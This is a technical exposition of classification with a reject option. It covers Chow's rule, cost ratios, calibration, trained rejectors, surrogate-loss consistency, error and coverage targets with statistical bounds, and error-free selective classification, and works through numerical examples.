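Take the smudged character from the first section (70% four, 25% nine, 5% other digits). Suppose an error costs 1, a full rejection costs 0.2 and every candidate after the first costs 0.1, because somebody has to choose between them. The options then have these expected costs:

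- 0.30 for answering "4",
- 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 for answering "4 or 9",
- 0.20 for rejecting.

The pair is the best of the three. Adding a third candidate would cost another 0.1 and reduce the chance of an error by at most 0.05. In general, a candidate is worth adding if its posterior probability is higher than the cost of listing it.

A shorter list of classes is useful only if it makes the next step easier. A clerk may choose faster between two digits than among ten, but the list saves little time if the clerk has to pull out the cheque and examine it anyway. With only two classes, a list of both is the same as a full rejection.

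### When the costs are unknown or in different units

As with equal error costs, only the ratios between the costs matter. The simplest two-class case has two such ratios, c_R / c_FN and c_R / c_FP. Giving each class its own reject cost adds a third.

This helps when the harms have no common unit. A hospital may be unable to put a dollar value on a missed cancer, but its doctors can say how many false alarms would be as bad as one missed cancer, and how many reviews would be as bad as one false alarm. If the answers are ten and two, a missed cancer costs 10, a false alarm 1 and a review 0.5. The answers are still value judgements, on which doctors and patients may differ. *Conservative Decisions with Risk Scores* (2025), which applies a reject option to the diagnosis of prostate cancer, stresses that false positives, like false negatives, can do significant harm.

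The same calculation can be run in reverse to find how bad each mistake is assumed to be relative to a review. If a clinic sends every patient with a 5% to 50% probability of disease for review, it treats a review as one twentieth as bad as a missed case and half as bad as a false alarm. If staff find those ratios unreasonable, they have a reason to change the thresholds.

A rough range for c_FN may be enough. Suppose it could be anywhere from 5 to 20, while c_FP is 1 and c_R is 0.5. The lower threshold then lies between 0.025 and 0.10, but the upper one stays at 0.50 because it doesn't depend on c_FN. The uncertainty affects only patients with probabilities from 2.5% to 10%. A patient at 30% should go to review for any c_FN in that range.

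For some applications even a range is hard to justify. Guan (2019), in *MOBA*, points out that costs are difficult to estimate and can change after the classifier is trained. Pietraszek found that the number of rejections was very sensitive to the reject cost, and proposed capping the reject rate instead of setting that cost. Guan's method limits the share of each class that the classifier may reject, then searches for pairs of thresholds where neither class's error rate can fall without the other's rising. Users can choose among these pairs once they know more about the costs.

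An overall cap on rejections can affect the two classes very differently. Guan and colleagues applied Pietraszek's capped method to a dataset on abalone in which 8% of cases were positive. With equal error costs and a 10% cap, the method rejected about 30% of the positive cases and 8% of the negative ones. Their own method, which caps each class separately at 10%, rejected 9% of the positives and 10% of the negatives.

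## Applying the rule with estimated probabilities and trained rejectors

Real classifiers must estimate posterior probabilities from examples. The plug-in rule applies Chow's rule to these estimates as if they were the true values, so it rejects a case when the highest estimated posterior is below 1 − d. The alternative is to train a model to decide directly when to reject.

The k-nearest-neighbour method is a simple way to estimate class probabilities. It finds the k training examples most similar to the new case and counts their labels. If seven of the ten nearest scans are fours, the estimated probability of a four is 0.70. This estimate approaches the true posterior only as k and the training set both grow without limit (Dalitz, 2009, *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*).

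With ten neighbours the estimates are noisy. A digit from group C in the running example has a true top-class posterior of 0.85. Even if all its neighbours share that posterior, there is an 18% chance that fewer than eight of them carry the most likely label. With d at 0.2, the plug-in rule then rejects a digit that it should label. For a digit from group D, whose true posterior is 0.70, the same assumption gives a 38% chance that eight or more neighbours carry the most likely label, and the rule then labels a digit that it should reject. Using 100 neighbours lowers the chance of wrongly rejecting the group C digit to about 7%, but the extra neighbours are less similar to the digit, so their posteriors may differ from its own.

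### What a wrong estimate costs

Take a classifier whose labels are fixed, and write r̂(x) for its estimate of the conditional error r(x). The plug-in rule compares r̂(x) with d, while Chow's rule compares r(x) with d. They disagree only when d lies between the two. The wrong decision then costs |r(x) − d| more than the right one, which is at most |r(x) − r̂(x)|. Averaging over all inputs gives

excess cost of the plug-in rule ≤ average of |r(x) − r̂(x)|.

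Suppose d is 0.2 and the estimated error is 0.05, so the rule issues a label. If the true error is 0.25, the label has an expected loss of 0.25, compared with 0.20 for rejection, so the excess loss is 0.05. If the true error is 0.90, the excess loss is 0.70, even though the estimate and the decision are the same. If the true error is 0.19, the estimate is still much too low, but the decision is right and there is no excess loss.

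Overconfidence can do more damage than underconfidence when an error carries a much larger loss than a rejection. Rejecting a case that should be labelled adds at most d to the loss, because the best possible label would have had zero loss, while labelling a case that should be rejected can add up to 1 − d. If d is 0.01, the second maximum is 99 times the first.

The classifier described earlier is overconfident about group D. At d = 0.2, labelling that group instead of rejecting it raises the total cost from 0.122 to 0.142, an increase of 0.02. The bound on this increase is 0.04, because the estimate is off by 0.20 on a fifth of the inputs.

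Bad estimates can also change the label. Suppose a model swaps the smudged character's probabilities, giving 70% to nine and 25% to four. At d = 0.4 it answers "9", with an expected loss of 0.75, while "4" would have had an expected loss of 0.30. The excess loss is therefore 0.45. When the label changes, the excess is at most twice the largest error in any single label's probability, so the limit here is 2 × 0.45 = 0.90.

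### How quickly the excess cost shrinks

Estimates only need to be accurate near the threshold. If every estimate is within ε of the true conditional error, the plug-in rule can go wrong only on inputs whose conditional error is within ε of d, and each of those mistakes costs at most ε. The excess cost is therefore at most

ε × (share of inputs with r(x) within ε of d).

With d at 0.2, the nearest conditional errors in the running example are 0.15 and 0.30, so estimates off by less than 0.05 give the right decision on every input. When conditional errors vary continuously, the share of inputs near d may shrink in proportion to ε, in which case halving the estimation error cuts the bound to a quarter.

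Herbei and Wegkamp studied this effect for two classes in *Classification with reject option* (2006). According to the summary in *Lasso type classifiers with a reject option* (2007), the excess cost with n training examples can shrink faster than 1/√n if the probability of the positive class is rarely close to d or 1 − d. The result covers both the plug-in rule and empirical risk minimisation, which picks the classifier in a fixed family that has the lowest cost on the training data. For a simple model whose estimation error shrinks like 1/√n, the argument above gives an excess cost that shrinks like 1/n, so a hundred times as much data cuts the excess to a hundredth instead of a tenth.

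The condition depends on the reject cost d as well as on the data. If a clinic's patients cluster around a 20% risk, the threshold is harder to apply at d = 0.2 than at d = 0.05.

### Calibration and ranking

Estimated probabilities can fail in two separate ways. They can be the wrong size, and they can put the cases in the wrong order.

Suppose a classifier reports top-class posteriors of 0.999, 0.99, 0.95, 0.88 and 0.75 for groups A to E. All are too high, but their order is right. With a cut-off of 0.80, the classifier labels group D when it should reject it. Raising the cut-off to 0.90 gives the same decisions as Chow's rule. In general, if the score is an increasing function g of the true posterior, the correct cut-off is g(1 − d), as Dalitz explains. An engineer can use a labelled sample to find the cut-off with the lowest loss, without knowing g.

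Suppose a classifier's confidence score does not distinguish crisp print from barely legible print. The classifier reports 0.77, their average accuracy, for both group A and group E, and the true accuracy for each of the other groups. This score is perfectly calibrated, since labels with a score of 0.77 are right 77% of the time. At d = 0.2 the classifier rejects groups A, D and E, for a total cost of 0.160, and no other cut-off on this score does better. A classifier that reports its overall accuracy, 0.808, for every input is also perfectly calibrated, but its score is useless for choosing which inputs to reject.

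Calibration guarantees that 1 − d is the best cut-off for a given score. Among cases with score s, a share 1 − s of the labels is wrong, so the average loss per case is 1 − s for labelling and d for rejecting. Labelling is therefore better when s is above 1 − d. The score's ranking of the cases determines how low the average loss can go with the best cut-off.

Calibration matters more to a designer who assigns a loss to rejection than to one who sets a target reject rate, because the second only needs to rank the cases.

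### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the most widely used way to recalibrate a trained neural network. The network computes a number for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T first:

probability of class j = exp(z_j / T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ / T).

A temperature T above 1 brings the class probabilities closer together and makes the network less confident. Engineers choose T on labelled data that the network did not see in training. Scaling by T does not change the predicted label, because the largest logit stays the largest.

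With two classes, the top probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/T)), where Δ is the difference between the logits and T is the temperature. A case with a larger Δ has a higher top probability at every temperature, so changing T doesn't change how cases rank. With three or more classes, the effect of T also depends on how the remaining probability is spread among the other classes, so the ranking can change.

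Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give an example with three classes:

| Logits | Top probability at T = 1 | Top probability at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

The input in the top row has two moderately strong rivals to its best label. The other input has one very close rival and one remote one. Raising the temperature lifts both moderate rivals substantially, but the other input's very close rival has almost no room to rise, so the order of the two inputs reverses.

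Such swaps don't require finely tuned logits. In Rabanser and Papernot's own example, the order reverses at about T = 1.7 and stays reversed at every higher temperature. This weakens their argument that swaps are rare because the two scores are equal only at isolated temperatures and only for finely tuned logits. How many pairs swap in practice is an empirical question, and earlier studies disagree about the effect. According to Rabanser and Papernot, Galil and colleagues (2023) found that temperature scaling can improve selection, while Zhu and colleagues (2022) argued that calibration can make it worse.

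*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a dissertation with a chapter on the same research, goes further and concludes that monotone calibration cannot improve selection at all. That is correct for any strictly increasing function of the score itself, but temperature scaling with three or more classes isn't such a function.

Some other recalibration methods damage the ranking. Histogram binning sorts scores into a few intervals and gives every case in an interval the same new score, which erases the ranking within that interval. If the reject rate requires rejecting only some of the cases in an interval, the choice among them is effectively random.

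### A separate threshold for each class

A single cut-off also fails when the estimates are wrong by different amounts for different classes. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated posteriors contain errors. They proposed a separate threshold for each class.

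Suppose a machine reads 100 characters as fours and 100 as nines. It reports a probability of 0.85 for each four, which is accurate, and 0.90 for each nine, of which only 70% are right. Let d be 0.2. A single cut-off has three possible results:

- Labelling everything costs 15 + 30 = 45.
- Rejecting only the fours, which have the lower reported score, costs 20 + 30 = 50.
- Rejecting everything costs 40.

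With a cut-off of 0.80 for fours and 0.95 for nines, the machine labels the fours and rejects the nines, which costs 15 + 20 = 35. No single cut-off can do this, because the nines have higher scores.

According to Dalitz, Fumera and colleagues choose the thresholds that maximise the accuracy of the labelled cases while keeping the reject rate below a set limit. In a test on remote-sensing images, they reported better results than with Chow's rule.

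Separate thresholds for each class can't do worse than a common one on the data used to choose them, since they could all be set equal, but they can do worse on new data. A classifier for ten digits needs ten thresholds instead of one, and a class with only a few examples gives little evidence about where its threshold should be.

### How far real classifiers fall short of ideal selection

Rabanser and Papernot compare selective classifiers with an oracle that accepts every correct label before any wrong one. If the classifier is right on a share a of all cases, the oracle's accuracy is 100% at any coverage up to a. At a higher coverage c, the oracle has to accept some wrong labels, and its accuracy is a/c. The gap is the oracle's accuracy minus the classifier's at the same coverage.

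Even with the true posteriors, Chow's rule is less accurate than the oracle. In the running example, where the classifier is right on 80.8% of inputs, the oracle has an accuracy of 100% at 60% coverage, while Chow's rule has 93%. Closing this gap would require knowing which 7% of the labels in groups A, B and C are wrong, and the inputs don't contain that information.

Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap to five sources:

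1. Bayes noise, the errors that remain even when the classifier issues the most likely label.
2. Approximation error, which arises when the model is too simple and issues worse labels than it could.
3. Ranking error, the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong cases.
4. Statistical noise from measuring on a finite test set, which shrinks like 1/√n.
5. Imperfect training and changes in the data after training.

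Their theorem bounds the gap by the sum of these terms, but its formulas need correcting. The approximation term is the average difference between the probability that the label is right and the probability that the case is positive. If a case has a 10% chance of being positive and the classifier labels it "negative", the difference is 0.8, even though that is the best label. If a case has a 40% chance of being positive and the classifier labels it "positive", the difference is 0, even though "negative" is more likely to be right. If every case is like the second, the gap at 40% coverage is 0.6, but the terms for noise, approximation and ranking add up to only 0.4, so the bound fails. The bound can be fixed by making the approximation term measure how much less likely the chosen label is to be right than the best one.

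The terms also overlap, since accepting the wrong cases raises the noise among the accepted ones. In the running example, a classifier that accepts a random 60% of inputs has a gap of 19.2 points. The noise term already equals the whole gap, and the ranking term adds another 12.2 points. An exact split would assign 7 points to the noise that remains with the best selection and 12.2 to ranking.

The experiments measure the whole gap and vary one factor at a time, so they don't depend on the faulty formula. The researchers trained three image networks of increasing size on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and on photographs of cars. The larger networks came closer to the oracle. On simulated data, more overlap between the classes widened the gap.

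They then compared four ways of scoring confidence on CIFAR-100:

- the top softmax probability,
- the same probability after temperature scaling,
- self-adaptive training, in which the network has an extra "abstain" class and training gradually replaces doubtful labels with the network's own predictions,
- an ensemble, which averages the probabilities of five networks trained from different starting points.

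Temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged. Self-adaptive training narrowed it slightly, and the ensemble narrowed it most. An ensemble can reorder cases because its members tend to give different answers on difficult inputs, which lowers the average confidence on those inputs even if each network assigns high confidence to its own answer.

In another test, Rabanser and Papernot trained a small second network to predict a classifier's mistakes from the classifier's internal features. If the second network predicts mistakes better than the classifier's own confidence score does, the features contain information about errors that the score leaves out. On CIFAR-10, the easier ten-category set, the second network did almost no better than any of the four scores. On CIFAR-100 it did much better than the softmax probability, with or without temperature scaling,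 but only a little better than self-adaptive training or the ensemble. On the car photographs it did only a little better than the ensemble, but improved more on the other three scores. Engineers can run the same test on their own classifier before deciding whether better scores are worth the effort.

A smaller experiment used Gemma 3, an open language model, on multiple-choice questions. Going from 4 to 12 billion parameters raised accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 59.6% to 74.5% and reduced the average gap over all coverages from 0.107 to 0.082. For the smaller model, the average gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of questions and 0.316 on the "noisiest" quarter. Rabanser and Papernot attribute this difference to Bayes noise, but they sorted the questions by agreement between humans and language models. A question with one clear answer that the models get wrong would also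 count as noisy, so part of the difference may come from missing knowledge, and a better model could reduce that part.

### Training a classifier to reject

Vapnik's principle is to avoid solving a harder problem as a step toward solving an easier one. Rejection requires only deciding which side of a threshold each posterior probability is on, which is easier than estimating every probability.

A classifier's total loss on the training data counts 1 for each error and d for each rejection. Minimising this total directly is computationally infeasible for most models, because the loss on each example jumps between 0, d and 1 and so doesn't show which small changes to the model would help. Researchers therefore minimise a smoother function, called a surrogate loss.

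Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008), in *Classification with a Reject Option Using a Hinge Loss*, proposed one for two classes, coded as y = +1 and y = −1. The model computes a score f(x) and answers +1 if the score is high, −1 if it is low, and neither if it is near zero. Let z = y × f(x), which is positive when the score is on the correct side. The surrogate loss is

- 1 − az if z is below 0,
- 1 − z if z is between 0 and 1,
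- 0 if z is 1 or more,

where a = (1 − d)/d. At d = 0.5, a is 1 and this is the ordinary hinge loss used in support vector machines. At d = 0.2, a is 4, so the loss rises four times as steeply on the wrong side of zero as on the right side.

To see how this leads to Chow's rule, let p be the probability that y is +1, and take a score f between 0 and 1. The expected loss is

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 + af) = 1 + f × [a(1 − p) − p].

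The expected loss falls as f increases only if p is greater than a(1 − p), which means p > 1 − d. The best score is therefore 1 when p is above 1 − d, by symmetry −1 when p is below d, and 0 in between. With d at 0.2 and p at 0.9, a score of 1 has an expected loss of 0.5 and a score of 0 has a loss of 1, so the model should answer +1. With p at 0.7, a score of 1 has an expected loss of 1.5, so 0 is better and the model should reject.

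The lowest expected surrogate loss on any input is min(r(x), d) / d, which is the expected loss of Chow's rule divided by d. A surrogate loss is consistent if the model that minimises its expected value makes the same decisions as Chow's rule, as it does here. Many papers call such losses "calibrated", but this sense of the word is unrelated to whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies.

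*On Reject and Refine Options in Multicategory Classification* (2017) describes the rule as rejecting where the best score is exactly 0. Scores learned from data are rarely exactly 0, so the model needs a band around zero in which it rejects. *Lasso type classifiers with a reject option* rejects when the score is between −τ and τ, for some τ from d to 1 − d. The classifier's excess cost is then no larger than its excess surrogate loss, so reducing that loss in training also limits the excess cost. *Support vector machines with a reject option* (2012) notes that a linear program can minimise the surrogate loss on the training data, because the loss consists of straight segments.

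The disadvantage is that the score contains little information beyond the decision. At d = 0.2, the best score is 1 whether p is 0.81 or 0.99. If the rejection penalty d changes, so does a, and the engineer has to retrain the model, whereas an engineer with good probability estimates only has to move the cut-off. In *Support Vector Machines with a Reject Option*, Grandvalet, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues (2008) compromised with a "double hinge" loss, designed to estimate probabilities accurately mainly near the two thresholds.

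### A separate model for the reject decision

When one score determines both the label and the rejection, the classifier rejects cases near the boundary between the labels. This works badly if the model is too simple for its scores to show where it makes mistakes. A character reader that separates fours from nines with a straight line might misread a dented four with high confidence because it falls far from the line. A separate rejector could learn that readings of dented characters are unreliable whatever their score.

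Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri developed this approach of training a predictor and a rejector together in *Learning with Rejection* (2016). *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) assigns the pair the usual costs of 0, 1 and d.

For a fixed predictor, the best rejector accepts exactly the inputs on which the predictor's conditional error is below d. If the predictor can represent the true posteriors, a threshold on its own score gives the same result. A separate rejector helps when the predictor is too limited to do this and the rejector can detect where the predictor is likely to be wrong.

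Training is harder because the cost depends on both the classifier and the rejector. For two classes, Cortes and colleagues proved consistency for exponential and hinge-based losses. For more classes, a 2019 analysis by Ni and colleagues concluded that the approach was unsuitable, since the natural extension was not consistent and a threshold on softmax probabilities could do better in practice. *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* and *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) later narrowed that conclusion. They find that more classes put a stricter condition on the loss, which the multi-class exponential loss fails but others, including the multi-class hinge loss, satisfy.

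### One yes-or-no question for each class

In *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, Charoenphakdee and colleagues train K two-way classifiers, one for each class, to decide whether the posterior probability of that class is above 1 − d. If a wrong "yes" costs 1 − d and a wrong "no" costs d, the two-class cut-off from the previous section, c_FP / (c_FN + c_FP), equals 1 − d.

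At d = 0.2, a wrong "yes" is penalized four times as heavily as a wrong "no". For the smudged character (70% four, 25% nine), every classifier should answer "no", so the machine rejects it. At d = 0.4, the classifier for fours should answer "yes", and the machine labels the character a four.

In practice one network computes a score g for each class, and a positive score means "yes". With a surrogate loss φ for the two-way problems, the loss on a training example with true label y is

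d × φ(g_y) + (1 − d) × Σ φ(−g_j), summed over all other classes j.

The machine issues a label if exactly one score is positive and rejects the case otherwise. When d is below 0.5, two classes can't both have posteriors above 1 − d, so if two scores are positive, at least one of the classifiers is wrong.

This method is consistent if and only if φ is consistent for ordinary two-class problems. Engineers can therefore choose any such φ that suits the data. The sigmoid loss, for example, can't be used to estimate probabilities, but it has an upper limit, so a few mislabelled training examples can't dominate the total loss.

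### Which methods are consistent

*Consistent Algorithms for Multiclass Classification with a Reject Option* (Ramaswamy, Tewari and Agarwal, 2015) gives three more consistent losses for any number of classes, with reject costs up to 1/2. One of them uses only about log K scores instead of K, or roughly ten for 1,000 classes.

| Method | Classes | Consistent losses |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in rule | Two | Logistic, squared, squared hinge and exponential, among others |
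| Bartlett and Wegkamp | Two | The hinge loss with slope a |
| Grandvalet and colleagues | Two | The double hinge loss, with suitable kernels |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Any number | Three losses, for d up to 1/2 |
| Separate rejector | Two | Exponential and hinge-based losses |
| Separate rejector | More than two | The multi-class hinge loss, but not the exponential |
| One question per class | Any number | Any loss that is consistent for ordinary two-class problems |

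Some learned rejectors are not designed to approximate Chow's rule. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (Soen, 2025) derives a rejector by learning an ideal joint distribution of inputs and labels and comparing it with the real one. This rejector is generally less aggressive than Chow's rule. If d is the true loss from a rejection and the posteriors are known, departing from Chow's rule can't lower the expected loss, but a less aggressive rejector might still suit a designer who is unsure of d or the posteriors.

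Consistency concerns the best possible model, with unlimited data and no restrictions on its form. A consistent method can still do badly with a small network or a few hundred examples. Consistency also gives no reason to prefer trained rejectors to the plug-in rule, since losses that estimate probabilities are consistent too, so the choice between them has to rest on experiments.

### Trained rejectors compared with confidence thresholds

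Charoenphakdee and colleagues compared their method with a temperature-scaled softmax threshold and other trained rejectors, at reject costs from 0.10 to 0.40. With clean labels, their method with the hinge loss was among the two best on the two-class problems, which included telling fours from nines. When they flipped a quarter of the training labels at random, the version with the sigmoid loss had the lowest cost in most tests, and some other methods did worse than rejecting every input.

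On problems with more classes, including images of digits and clothing, the softmax threshold's cost barely changed with the reject cost, because the network was overconfident and labelled nearly everything, even after temperature scaling. The researchers suggest that tuning did little to lower the network's confidence because its accuracy on the tuning data was above 90%. The softmax method performed worse despite having extra labelled data for tuning.

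This result contradicts Ni and colleagues' finding that the softmax threshold could outperform a trained rejector, although they tested a different kind, in which the rejector is separate from the classifier. Rabanser and Papernot's 2025 results fall between these two findings, since self-adaptive training had only a small advantage over the softmax probability.

The results probably differ partly because the studies measured performance differently. Charoenphakdee and colleagues measured the total cost with the softmax cut-off fixed at 1 − d, so overconfidence counted against the softmax method even where it ranked inputs well. Rabanser and Papernot compared methods at equal coverage, which is equivalent to giving each method the cut-off that produces that coverage. An engineer who can choose the cut-off on labelled data should therefore expect less from a trained rejector than the 2021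 results suggest. The largest improvement in the 2025 comparison came from the ensemble, which uses an ordinary confidence threshold and no trained rejector, but takes five times as much computation to train and run.

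## Setting an error target or a coverage target instead of a price

Some designers can't put a price on rejection but know what result they need. A bank may promise that its machine misreads at most one in 1,000 of the digits it labels, or a clinic may have enough staff to review 30% of its scans. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the term "selective classification" for classification with a reject option, and described its essence as trading coverage for accuracy. A designer can fix either side of this trade:

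- With an error target, the classifier should have the highest coverage possible while keeping its selective risk at or below a limit λ.
- With a coverage target, it should have the lowest selective risk possible while labelling at least a required share of cases.

Franc, Prusa and Voracek proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that both problems have the same kind of solution as Chow's. The classifier gives the most likely label when the conditional error is below a threshold, rejects the case when the error is above it, and labels a certain fraction of the cases exactly at the threshold. If the classifier's labels are fixed and not always the best ones, it is still optimal to select cases by a threshold on the conditional error of those labels.

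The three researchers trace the error-target problem to Pietraszek. They knew of no earlier formal definition of the coverage-target problem, though it is nearly the same as Chow's second criterion from 1957, the lowest error rate for a given reject rate.

### A 10% error target in the running example

With a target of 10%, each label the machine issues adds 0.10 to the errors allowed and r(x) to the errors expected. The selective risk meets the target as long as the errors expected don't exceed the errors allowed. The table shows both numbers for 1,000 inputs from the running example.

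| Group | Inputs | Expected errors | Errors allowed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 2 | 20 | +18 |
| B | 200 | 10 | 20 | +10 |
| C | 200 | 30 | 20 | −10 |
| D | 200 | 60 | 20 | −40 |
| E | 200 | 90 | 20 | −70 |

Groups A and B leave 28 errors to spare, and group C uses 10 of them. The remaining 18 are enough for 45% of group D, since the whole group would need 40. The machine labels 690 inputs, 600 from the first three groups and 90 from group D, and gets 69 of them wrong. Its selective risk is 10% and its coverage is 69%.

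Labelling an input raises coverage by the same amount whichever group it comes from, but inputs with a higher conditional error use up more of the allowance. The machine should therefore label inputs in order of conditional error, lowest first, until the allowance runs out. With a coverage target, it labels inputs in the same order but stops when it reaches the target. To label 70% of inputs, the machine accepts half of group D, and its selective risk is 72/700, or 10.3%.

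Choosing at random within group D means treating identical smudges differently. The proof requires only that the machine label 45% of the group, so the machine can pick them in any other way that keeps their conditional error at 0.30. If the machine must treat the whole group alike, it has to reject all of it, and coverage falls to 60%. This problem doesn't arise when conditional errors vary continuously.

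### The target is an average and the threshold is not

The threshold in this example is a conditional error of 0.30, three times the target of 0.10. It can be higher than the target because the target applies to the average error over all issued labels, and the easy inputs bring that average down.

People often confuse the two and reject every input whose top-class posterior is below 0.90. In the example, this leaves only groups A and B, with 40% coverage and a selective risk of 3%. Coverage falls by 29 percentage points to achieve more accuracy than the target requires. The opposite mistake is to assume that each issued label is at least 90% likely to be right. About 13% of the issued labels come from group D, and 30% of those are wrong.

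The threshold for an error target also depends on the mix of inputs. Suppose better printing raises group A to 50% of inputs, while group B stays at 20% and the other groups fall to 10% each. The machine can now label all of groups A to D and 86% of group E within the 10% target, even though nearly half its labels in group E are wrong. The smudges in group E are no easier to read than before, but the extra crisp digits lower the average error rate enough to include them. With a price of d = 0.2, Chow's rule would reject group E under either mix.

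Every error target implies a value of d, which is how bad a rejection is relative to an error. A threshold of 0.30 is right for a designer who thinks a rejection is 0.30 times as bad as an error. If d is actually 0.01, the 10% target is far too lax. Counting an error as a loss of 1, it gives an average loss of 0.072, compared with 0.010 for Chow's rule. This calculation is worth doing when a contract sets the target as a round number.

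### Choosing the threshold from data

The obvious way to aim for a 10% error rate is to use a validation set, which is a set of labelled cases that the classifier didn't see in training, and find the lowest confidence cut-off at which at most 10% of the labels it issues are wrong. The true error rate can still exceed 10%, because the error rate on a validation set is partly luck and will be lower than the true rate about half the time. Searching through many cut-offs makes this worse, because the search favours cut-offs whose validation error rates are low by chance.

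A binomial bound allows for luck. Suppose the classifier issues labels on m validation cases and gets k of them wrong. The upper bound b is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would occur with probability δ:

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ (m choose j) bʲ (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ.

If the classifier makes no errors on 300 labelled cases and δ is 0.05, this becomes (1 − b)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so b is about 0.01. The engineers can be 95% confident that the selective risk is at most about 1%. One error would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

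The bound is valid for one cut-off chosen in advance. In 2017 Geifman and El-Yaniv, in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a procedure that searches for a good cut-off and adjusts the bound for the search. Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026), in *When should we trust the annotation?*, describe its steps:

1. Sort the n validation cases by confidence.
2. Try a cut-off in the middle and compute the bound for the cases above it, using δ divided by the number of cut-offs that the search may try.
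3. If the bound is below the target, try a lower cut-off, which accepts more cases. Otherwise try a higher one.
4. Keep halving the range, which takes at most log₂ n steps, rounded up.

If the search tries nine cut-offs and each bound fails with probability δ/9, then all nine bounds hold with probability at least 1 − δ. Strictly, this argument is valid only if the cut-offs are fixed before anyone looks at the validation labels, but this search uses earlier results to choose each new cut-off. Engineers can avoid the problem by fixing a list of cut-offs in advance.

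Suppose 500 validation cases come from the running example. The classifier labels the 300 in groups A, B and C and gets 21 wrong, the expected 7%. For a single cut-off chosen in advance, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 9.9%, just under the 10% target. If the cut-off is instead chosen from nine candidates, the bound rises to 11.6%, so the machine can't accept all three groups. With 2,000 validation cases in the same proportions, that bound would fall to about 9% and the machine could accept them.

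### How much coverage the guarantee costs

Gogulapati (2026) measured this effect in *ShiftGuard* on the ten-category image set CIFAR-10. The classifier was right on 92.9% of test images, and the target selective risk was 5%. Gogulapati fixed 315 combinations of scoring method, cut-off and validation-set size in advance and corrected the bound for all of them. The results below are for the best-performing score, the entropy of the predicted probabilities.

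| Validation images | Coverage on test images |
|---|---|
| 250 | 70.8% |
| 500 | 80.6% |
| 1,000 | 84.8% |

The chosen cut-off accepted 846 of the 1,000 validation images, with 15 errors. The upper bound on the error rate was 4.0%, but would have been about 2.7% without the correction for 315 combinations. On the test images, 2.1% of the issued labels were wrong, well below the 5% target. A looser cut-off, which the study certified only for a 10% target, labelled 94.0% of test images, with 4.4% of those labels wrong. It would have met the 5% target on the test set, but 1,000 validation images were too few to establish this beforehand, so the classifier rejected an extra 9% of images. The study trained only one network, so the exact figures could differ with another.

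Jürgens and colleagues applied the 2017 procedure to a harder problem, identifying molecules from their mass spectra. Their model ranks up to 256 candidate molecules for each spectrum. It puts the right one among the top 20 for 47.6% of spectra, so it misses 52.4%. With a target of 50% misses and a δ of 0.001, the procedure accepted up to 87% of spectra. The model ranked the right molecule first for only 13.1% of spectra, and for that task the procedure could guarantee its targets only on a small part of the data.

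The observed error rates stayed below every target tested. However, the 17,556 test spectra came from only 2,998 molecules, about six per molecule. Spectra of the same molecule aren't independent, so the bound may be too optimistic for new molecules.

### Controlling the average error instead

The binomial bound holds with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. Conformal risk control instead keeps the error rate at or below the target on average over the validation sets that the engineers might have drawn. Any one validation set can still lead to a cut-off whose error rate is above the target. The method requires the validation cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

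The basic method works for losses that can only fall as the cut-off rises, such as the generalized risk. It allows for the possibility that the next case will be an error by choosing the lowest cut-off at which

(validation errors + 1) / (n + 1)

is at most the target. With 500 validation cases and a generalized-risk target of 5%, the classifier may make up to 24 errors. Labelling groups A, B and C in the earlier sample gives 21, so the machine can accept all three.

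Selective risk is harder to control because the number of issued labels also changes with the cut-off. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) assigns a loss of 0 to a right label, 1 to a wrong label and α to a rejection, where α is the target. The average loss is then at most α exactly when the selective risk is at most α. But raising the cut-off can increase the loss, because it may turn a right label into a rejection. The standard proof therefore fails, so the paper derives a bound from how stable the choice of cut-off is under small changes to the validation data.

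Another difficulty is that once a classifier has rejected some cases, the accepted ones are generally no longer exchangeable with the whole validation set. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) addresses this by comparing accepted cases only with other accepted cases, and by requiring a selection rule that ignores the order in which cases arrive. A machine that labels only the first 100 digits each morning would violate that requirement.

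### Classifiers that never make a mistake

El-Yaniv and Wiener studied selective classification without noise, where each input has only one possible label and some classifier in the family under consideration labels every input correctly. The true posteriors are all 0 or 1, so Chow's rule would never reject an input. The only uncertainty is which classifier in the family is correct.

A classifier can avoid all errors in this setting by labelling an input only when all members of the family that fit the training data give it the same label. The right classifier is one of them, so a unanimous label must be correct. Chow's error-free machine from 1957 works on a similar principle.

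Suppose parts longer than some unknown length are faulty. In the training data, the longest good part is 31 mm and the shortest faulty one is 34 mm. The classifier can safely label parts up to 31 mm as good and parts of 34 mm or more as faulty, but it must reject those in between. If lengths are spread evenly, a training set of 100 parts leaves a gap that contains about 2% of parts on average.

Other families of classifiers require far more rejection. Suppose a part is faulty if its length falls within some unknown range, which may be arbitrarily narrow or empty, and every part in the training data is good. A narrow faulty range could still lie between any two training lengths, so the classifiers that fit the data disagree about every new length. The error-free classifier must then reject every part whose exact length isn't in the training data, however many training examples it has.

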